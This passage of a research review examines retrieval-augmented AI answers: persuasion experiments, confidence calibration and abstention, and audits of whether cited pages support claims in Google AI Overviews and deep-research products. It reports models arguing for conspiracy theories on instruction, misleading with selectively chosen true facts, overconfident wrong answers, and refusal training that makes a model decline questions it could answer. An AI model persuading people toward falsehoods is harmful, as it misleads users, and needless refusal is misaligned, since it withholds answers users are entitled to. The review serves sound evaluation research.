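| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot moved people towards the theory about as far as it moved them away. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it. Large shifts, however, were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

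Telling the model to be accurate cut the movement towards the theory by about two-thirds and barely affected the movement away from it. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory despite being told to. This happened about 15% of the time. Often the model began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

Retrieval might work in a similar way. A model that has to find a page for each claim has fewer chances to invent evidence, and a search for support may turn up a refutation. But the effect depends on the model and its instructions. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5.2 was told to raise belief in the theories, it mostly refused to promote them or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6 usually complied and raised belief by 23.2 points.

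In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for one of two answers to each quiz question. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong.

That gap exaggerates the advantage of truth, because many people would have chosen the right answer anyway. If 70% would have done so without help, Claude would have raised the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by about 16 when it argued against it. Liu and colleagues did find that Claude made people more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

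Both experiments assigned the model a side to argue, but a search assistant is not normally told to defend a wrong answer. Its mistakes are more likely to come from a poor source, or from a good source that addresses a slightly different question. People might find these mistakes easier to doubt than a deliberate argument for a falsehood, or they might find them harder to doubt because the answer may correctly quote a respectable page.

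Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from using true facts to support a false conclusion. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead with true facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context, much like the cherry-picking that WebGPT's developers feared. A reader who checked the citations might find that every page supported its sentence and still come away believing something false.

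None of these experiments is a direct test, which would give people answers to the same questions from systems with and without retrieval, including each system's actual mistakes, and measure how much people's beliefs change. The experiments make it plausible that wrong answers gain as much persuasiveness as right ones when a model argues for a side, but they don't show whether retrieval has that effect when a model is just answering a question.

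## Does the model know when the retrieved evidence is not enough?

When a search turns up only poor evidence, a model should decline to answer or state less confidence. Most of the models researchers have tested don't do this well. They often answer when they should decline, decline when they could have answered, and state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Some do better, and even overconfident models tend to give their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones.

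### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers ask the model for a confidence with each answer, sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The vertical bars mean the size of the gap, regardless of its sign. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

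Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 answers with 90% confidence and gets 72 of them right (90%). It gives the other 20 with 60% confidence and gets 8 right (40%).

ECE = 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.04

An error of 4 points can hide overconfidence on questions where the search found nothing useful. Suppose the search found a useful page for 60 of the 80 questions in the upper bin, and the model got all 60 right. For the other 20, the search found nothing useful, and the model got 12 right, or 60%. With an average confidence of 90% in both groups, the model was 10 points underconfident with good evidence and 30 points overconfident without it, and the two errors cancel out. Across both bins, the model gave 20 wrong answers, with an average confidence of 72%.

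For this reason, some researchers also report the average confidence on wrong answers alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and a model can lower it by getting more answers right as well as by becoming better calibrated.

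### Answering more and declining less

To test whether models decline to answer at the right times, researchers need to know whether the retrieved text was enough to answer each question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, correct or not. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Software can apply this definition to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with them 93% of the time. They then used Gemini to label their test questions.

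Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions, GPT-4o on 34.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100%. With documents, they abstained on 52%, 31.2% and 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient and they should have abstained.

Even with insufficient text, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly, mostly from knowledge learned in training. In other cases, the text filled a gap in that knowledge, or the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

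Questions that no search can answer give a cleaner test, because declining is always correct. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half were unanswerable, and the researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out essential information, such as which Georgia the user meant when asking for its capital.

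Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, which is small compared with the gain in accuracy. The bigger problem is that the models answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

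The kind of page the search found made a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. When all the documents indicated there was no answer, six models correctly abstained 89–99% of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models abstained only 16–20% of the time. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated there was no answer. People seldom write pages about what isn't known, so a search rarely turns up a statement that a question has no answer.

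### How unhelpful passages affect confidence

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave small open models no passages, ten unhelpful passages on related subjects, or a mixture that included one passage with the answer. They asked each question 16 times and treated the agreement among the answers as the model's confidence. The table shows Brier scores, excluding refusals, for a Llama model in English and a Qwen model in Chinese.

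| Passages in the context | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| One helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One good passage improved the score sharply, and adding ten unhelpful ones barely changed it. Part of the improvement is greater accuracy. With only unhelpful passages, the score got worse, though hardly at all in Chinese.

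That last result depends on how the researchers measured confidence. They also asked the models in four ways to state their confidence in words or numbers, and adding ten unhelpful passages improved the score on all four in both languages. The benefit of a good passage is therefore better established than the harm from bad ones.

Unhelpful passages also made the Qwen model refuse more often. It refused 2.7% of questions with no passages and 36.3% with ten unhelpful ones, and about half of those refusals were on questions it could have answered unaided. The instruction-tuned Gemma model that Yeh and Li tested showed the same pattern more strongly. Retrieval can therefore lead a model to refuse too rarely or too often, depending on the model and the passages it retrieves.

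Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found poor calibration in four other open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models read three Wikipedia passages per question and stated a confidence. Their average expected calibration error across four sets of questions ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. The researchers cite earlier work in which anything above 0.25 counts as unsatisfactory.

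They then gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, along with two more passages. When the added passages were irrelevant, or related but uninformative, average confidence went up. When they contradicted the correct passage, calibration error rose the most, but confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, so a reader could not tell from the confidence score that the sources disagreed. A conflict between sources should lower confidence even when the model gives the right answer.

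### Search compared with running code

Other tools may affect a model's confidence differently from search. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three conditions: without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after training to use one. The search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical. The table gives the model's average confidence (%) on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the differences.

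| Question set | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while code lowered it. Search also raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training.

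Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback. Faulty code often crashes or returns an error message, which gives the model a sign that something has gone wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and pages that share words with the question can look like support for an answer. The model may also treat having searched as due diligence, whatever the search found.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The two tools were tested on different subjects, and the model started out more confident in mathematics, so its confidence could drop further there. The instruction to use code also cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so confidence may have dropped because the model had trouble using the tool. An experiment that used the same questions and varied only whether the search tool reported failures would be more convincing. Even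 the lower confidence level was still nearly 90% for wrong answers.

### Confidence after long searches

Calibration is harder on questions that take many searches, because the model has to judge all the evidence it has gathered. OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in 2025, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 such questions in Chinese for *BrowseComp-ZH*. Calibration error was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 without search and 65% for DeepSeek's search product. The researchers conclude that search increases calibration error and say BrowseComp showed the same trend.

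Their other results don't fit that conclusion well. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches many times, had an error of 9%, the lowest of the 24 systems. The nine search products averaged 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 models without browsing. These were mostly different models, so the averages don't show that search helps either. DeepSeek's accuracy also fell from 23.2% to 7.6% with search. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have dropped by about 10 points, less than its accuracy did. The grading instructions counted a missing confidence score as 100%, which would exaggerate the error of any system that left it out.

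The choice of model seems to matter more than whether it searches. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gave agents the same search engine and a fixed collection of documents. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 54.7%. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, got 63.5% right, with a calibration error of 16.8%.

A given agent's calibration still gets worse when the evidence is harder to work with. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports that when researchers translated the documents in that collection into other languages, accuracy with one strong search engine fell by roughly 16 to 23 points. The agents generally searched more, but this didn't recover the lost accuracy, and their calibration error rose.

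A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if higher scores go with better answers. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, on BrowseComp. When the models stated 90–94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than double the overall average. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that other agents' confidence was also consistently too high but still useful for ranking.

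Ou and colleagues used the ranking to decide when an agent should try again. If its confidence fell below a threshold, it started over, up to ten times. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. The instructions told the models to assume that every question had an answer and not to say they couldn't find one. Low confidence scores were the only way they could express doubt, so a product that hides the score would show the user a guess with no sign that it was uncertain.

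### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the models above are small or more than a year old. The closest evidence on recent ones comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which tested flagship models from six companies. The models searched a folder of invented finance and insurance documents rather than the web. Each model answered 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with many irrelevant ones added.

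With the full folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. It averaged 98.4% confidence on those answers but got 81.4% of them right. Anthropic's Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy in the same range, at 93.5% and 88.9%. Fable 5 also gave low confidence scores more often. It gave six answers less than 60% confidence, and only one of them was right.

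The expected calibration error, calculated from the four confidence ranges that Sánchez reports, was about 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.10 for Fable 5 with the irrelevant documents included. With only the relevant documents, it was about 0.16 and 0.05. The irrelevant documents made calibration somewhat worse for both models, but the difference between the models was larger than the effect of the documents.

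Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a confidence score had a score of at least 80%. That figure is probably too high, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading lowered it to about 50%. No model abstained, but the required format asked for an answer and the scoring gave no credit for declining. The study has 41 questions and a single author, who works for a company in the field, so it can't rank the models reliably. It does suggest that stronger models alone haven't solved the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 frontier models that doesn't focus on retrieval, also found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

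### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Xie and colleagues tried telling six models that abstaining was acceptable, showing them examples of it, and having them assess whether the question was answerable before they replied. The examples worked best, raising correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

This favorable result depends on the test's mix of questions, half of which were unanswerable. If only 50 in every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the examples would, at the same rates, prevent about 7 unfounded answers and lose about 17 correct ones. They would prevent more unfounded answers than they lost correct ones only if more than about 12% of questions were unanswerable. Even below that level, using them could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, as in medicine.

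Developers can make the trade-off adjustable by adding a check on each answer. Joren and colleagues combined the model's own confidence with a smaller model's rating of whether the text was sufficient, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers, among the questions the system did answer, by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Like GopherCite's reward model, the check is separate from the model that writes the answer, so developers can set a strict threshold for one use and a loose one for another. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above k / (k + 1), which is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. An overconfident model will pass such a threshold too often unless developers first adjust its scores to match how often it is right.

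Training can improve the models' confidence scores. Liu and colleagues selected about 2,000 of the models' own responses in which the model correctly judged each passage, followed rules for handling noise, and stated a confidence that matched the result. Training on these responses lowered average ECE across the four models from about 0.41 to 0.30, and three of the four kept or improved their accuracy. Putting the rules in the prompt without training achieved about half that reduction. Even after training, the models remained above the 0.25 that the researchers treat as a limit.

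Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. One version gave a point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. On Natural Questions, it cut Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under that rule, a right answer and a wrong answer with zero confidence both score zero, which gives the model a safe way to fail. The researchers' preferred reward keeps the two apart, where q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and β₁ and β₂ are positive constants:

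reward if right = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward if wrong = −β₂ × q²

A right answer now always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0, so the model still gains from trying. ECE fell less, to 0.303, but accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%. On questions from outside the training data, ECE fell by about two-thirds in each of the three models tested, and accuracy changed by no more than two points.

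*DualStake* (2026) extends this kind of training to deep research agents by having them report confidence in the evidence and in the answer separately. Separate scores suit grounded answers because a model can have high confidence in a fact from memory while the pages it found barely support it, a difference that a single score can't show. Better scores help only if the product displays them and readers act on them, and calibration tests don't measure whether either happens.

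Training a model to refuse has the clearest drawback, which is that the model wrongly withholds answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen model in two ways. R-tuning taught it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong without documents. The other method did much the same, but with unhelpful passages in the context. In the table, a good outcome is either a correct answer or a proper refusal.

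| Training | Refused, ten unhelpful passages | Good outcomes, ten unhelpful passages | Refused, one helpful passage | Good outcomes, one helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 71.7% | 45.7% | 7.0% | 83.0% |
| Training with unhelpful passages | 42.3% | 62.0% | 23.0% | 78.7% |

Training with unhelpful passages more than doubled the good outcomes when the search had failed. But the trained model also refused 23% of questions when one of its ten passages contained the answer, whereas the untrained model refused none. It had learned to decline when it didn't know the answer from memory, which is when retrieval is most useful. Joren and colleagues had mixed results from a similar approach. Training on "I don't know" examples could make a Mistral model abstain more, but it then gave fewer correct answers, and the trained models still gave wrong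 answers more often than they declined.

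## Do the cited pages support the claims?

Anyone can open a cited page and see whether it supports the claim, which is easier than judging how confident a model should be. Researchers have checked more than 100,000 claims this way, mostly with software. The share of claims without support ranges from 11% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the audits were designed, but some systems are also far worse than others. Even in the large audit with the lowest rate, more than half of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

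### How an audit works

Auditors first split an answer into single claims, because one sentence may contain several and a page may support only some of them. They then download the cited pages and judge whether the text supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. They usually use language models for the splitting and judging, and people check a sample of the results.

Two measures summarise the outcome. The 2023 audit of search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang reported both:

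citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that make a claim

Suppose a chatbot gives this invented answer about a ferry, citing pages A, B and C:

| Sentence | Cited | Content of the pages |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing takes 40 minutes. | A, B | Both give 40 minutes |
| Ferries run every day in winter. | B | B lists no Sunday ferries in winter |
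| A return ticket costs €18. | C | C gives this price |
| Bicycles travel free. | None | A confirms this |

Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. Two of the four sentences are fully supported by their citations, so recall is 50%. If the chatbot had cited only page C, precision would be 100% and recall 25%.

Whether the bicycle sentence counts as supported depends on the auditor's rule. An auditor who checks each sentence against its own citations will find that half of the sentences lack support, but only a quarter do if the auditor accepts support from any page cited in the answer.

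### Google's AI Overviews

The largest audit is by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. It gave each claim one of five labels:

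| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim | Content of the cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners* | Direct confirmation |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | One page gives 2023, another 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The craft loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
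| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | No mention of AXS |

The researchers counted the first two labels as supported and the other three as unsupported, which makes 11.0% of claims unsupported. In 4.1% of claims, the overview conflicted with a cited page or the pages conflicted with each other. The retrieved text didn't address the other 7.0%.

The 7.0% is less certain, because Google may have used text that the researchers couldn't get. They did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also affected the counts of both kinds of failure, because Google takes forecasts from live data and the figures on the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers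 saved them.

Xu and colleagues treat 5.3% as a floor, but it still includes some of these weather claims, so the true rate could be a little lower. Other choices made the audit lenient. It counted the Oscars example as supported, although the page was about the wrong year, and it accepted support for a claim from any page the overview cited. The software also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews. For example, it extracted ABC and NFL Network but not ESPN from a list of channels showing the NFL draft. Its verdicts on the claims it did extract matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 cases.

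These findings don't fit Google's statement that overviews show only information that top search results support. Some claims were unsupported, and 29.8% of the websites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

Citing more credible sources probably wouldn't fix much of this. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims. They scored websites from 0 to 1 with an index that combines several credibility ratings. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first page of results, although one alternative index showed no clear difference.

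That makes sense, because a credible page supports a claim only if the claim matches the page's content, and a model can misreport a good page as easily as a bad one. In the Artemis example, the page described the flight path correctly, but the overview described it as an orbit. Weak sources didn't cause most of the failures, so choosing sites more strictly wouldn't prevent most of them. Google would have to improve how the model writes from its sources, or check the text afterwards.

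### Medical questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support. In September 2026 they asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions published by OpenAI. Physicians had written a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should include and avoid. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

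The overviews contained 24,060 statements, but only about half had citations that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and most of the rest were headings or conversational text. HallOumi, a model built to check claims against documents, classified 47.1% of the checkable statements as supported by the cited pages. In one overview, Google told a parent to keep their child awake after the child bumped their head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

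HallOumi was stricter than human coders. Its labels differed from theirs on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases the coders thought the page supported the statement. Correcting for such errors raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval: 45.3% to 68.6%).

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' rubrics. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Citation support was almost uncorrelated with the combined score, with a rank correlation of 0.01 overall and 0.06 among shorter questions. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%).

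This doesn't mean that support is unrelated to truth. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for omissions rather than false statements. A citation check covers only what an overview says, so it misses most of what lowered the scores. Errors by the two automatic graders would also weaken any correlation between support and accuracy. Still, a reader who finds that the citations support the claims has learned almost nothing about whether the overview as a whole gives good medical advice. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mostly from memory and find citations afterwards, which an audit of support can't detect.

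### Three audits from 2025

SourceCheckup, an automated checker that Wu and colleagues described in 2025, was also designed for medical answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), in tests with SourceCheckup, the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models. About 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements still lacked support when it could search the web.

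*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether chatbots could identify news articles from excerpts. It is often quoted alongside such figures, but it didn't measure how often cited pages support claims. The Tow Center gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. A Google search found every article within the first three results. The chatbots also rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 responses.

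*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested search and deep research products on 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. More than half were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. The rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement. A statement counted as unsupported only if none of the sources listed in the answer backed it.

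| Deep research product | Relevant statements without support | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The second column of figures shows citation precision. Venkit and colleagues also measured a form of recall, which they call thoroughness. They listed every pair of a statement and a source that supports it, then calculated the percentage of those pairs that the answer cited. The ferry answer would score 75%, because it cites three of the four supporting pairs and misses the one between the bicycle sentence and page A. GPT-5 scored 87.5% on this measure and Perplexity 9.1%.

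The large gap between GPT-5 and the others is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain, especially the most extreme ones. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. At 58% precision, three or four of those citations should have supported their statements. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, the average report contained fewer than one supported relevant statement. Both figures can be true only if most of the supporting citations were attached to statements that the audit had set aside as irrelevant. The automatic judge's ratings also correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 checks).

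### Why the rates differ

Another audit helps explain the differences. Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, tested AI Overviews for the New York Times and described the results in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026). Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, and a newer version of its checker.

| Audit | Systems tested | Evidence that counted | Share without support |
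|---|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup | GPT-4o with search | Cited sources | About 30% of statements |
| Venkit and colleagues | Five deep research products, 2025 | Any source listed in the answer | 12.5–97.5% of relevant statements |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, early 2026 | The cited passages | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Any page the overview cited | 11.0% of claims |
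| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | Pages cited for that statement | About 43% of cited statements |

The last three audits all tested the same Google product within a year, yet their rates differ by a factor of four. Health had the highest support of any topic in the trending searches, at 94.8%, so the subject doesn't explain the gap. The type of question may explain more. Trending searches tend to be short and about current events, and roughly half concerned sport. HealthBench questions are typically about 30 words long and often describe a patient's situation, so Google is less likely to find a page that covers all of it. But support in the medical audit fell only from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex, so complexity is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

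What each audit counted as evidence probably matters at least as much. Oumi compared each claim with the specific passages Google linked to. Agnoli and colleagues used the full pages attached to a statement, and Xu and colleagues accepted any page in the overview. A true detail from a different paragraph of the same page could therefore fail Oumi's test and pass the other two. The audits also used different models as judges, and HallOumi's strictness inflates the unsupported rate in the medical audit before correction.

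Whether a study counts claims or whole responses can change the result even more. In the trending searches, 11.0% of claims lacked support, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, because an overview made about 13 claims on average. SourceCheckup's range of 50–90% is a share of whole responses, but Xu and colleagues quote it as a share of statements, which makes the older systems look much worse beside the 11% they found themselves.

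The medical audit's 56.7% excludes uncited claims, so it is closer to precision than to recall. If uncited factual statements counted as failures, the supported share would drop to about 40%.

### What newer systems have changed

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health information, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Newer systems have improved most at citing sources that exist.

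The Tow Center's result, in which 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, is out of date. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that for 12 of 14 models writing research reports, more than 94% of links worked. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of cited addresses were still invented.

A link can work and lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In the same test of 14 models, the cited pages could fail to support specific claims nearly half the time. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar pattern when three open models answered unsolved biomedical questions. Almost all the papers they cited existed, but only 37.4% of those citations fully supported the claim. Another 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

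The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, 2026), in which two urologists asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024, using GPT-4o, and in August 2026, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The share of high-quality sources rose from 77.4% to 96.9%, but the share that fully supported their claims rose only from 80.1% to 86.4%, a change of borderline statistical significance. Of the remaining sources in 2026, 2.6% of the total gave no support and the others supported part of what ChatGPT attributed to them. This is further evidence that source quality and support are separate problems, and that developers have made faster progress on quality.

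Newer models don't always cite better. Oumi tested AI Overviews before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

DeepTRACE's ranking of products is also out of date, since companies have replaced the models behind them. Its GPT-5 results still show that a finding about one product may not hold for another, even when both use the same model. The deep research mode left 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported, while the ordinary search mode left 58.9% unsupported.

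### Citing while writing or afterwards

Products may differ partly because they add citations at different stages. A model can cite as it writes, choosing a source for each sentence before writing the next, or the system can add citations to a finished draft, as Anthropic's research feature does. The second method lets the system search using a complete sentence, so it can find support for more claims.

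Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four sets of questions, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Coverage is the share of the correct sources that appear in the answer. Correctness is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low.

| Question set | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
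|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Only FEVER shows a real trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Citing while writing produced few citations there, but nearly all of them were right. Citing afterwards covered far more claims, with more mistakes. On ALCE, citing afterwards was better on both measures, and on the scientific papers the two approaches were almost equal.

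If the system found only 27% of the correct sources on FEVER, its recall should be 27%, and its correctness could not exceed about 43%. The reported correctness score presumably covers only claims where the system gave a citation. A system that cites rarely can then score very well, like the ferry answer with its single citation to page C.

Human reviewers mildly favoured adding citations after writing. They found the evidence backed every claim in 78% of those answers, compared with 69% when the model cited while writing. But one of the methods that cited afterwards also searched repeatedly and verified its citations, which could account for some of the difference.

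Retrieving documents made a bigger difference than whether the system cited them during or after writing. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% for models that cited while writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing while writing where precision matters most. That seems reasonable for a small model, but a stronger one might not face the same trade-off.

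### True claims without support

All of these audits compare claims with the cited pages rather than with the facts, so an unsupported claim may still be true. In Oumi's test, about 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. So about half gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support. That claim wasn't necessarily the answer itself, because Oumi checked support for everything in the overview but checked accuracy only on the question asked.

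A claim can be false even when its citation supports it. Google's overview about eating rocks, for example, would pass a check of citation support. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, therefore uses an automated judge to check each claim twice, first against its original citation and then against all the available evidence. The judge may not use new evidence to make up for a bad citation, so a true claim with a useless reference fails the first check and passes the second.

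## Did the cited page shape the answer?

Audits of citation support can't show whether a model used a page or took the claim from memory and added the link afterwards. To find out, researchers have to change what the model reads and ask again. The most direct test of this kind used small open models. Of the claims that could be checked, 1–16% came from memory, and the larger of these models cited a page for nearly all of their claims from memory. The 57% figure that other papers often quote measures something else.

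### Four answers about Berlin

The definition comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper that separated faithfulness from support. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the system retrieved the page
- the page supports the claim
- the page had a causal effect on the claim

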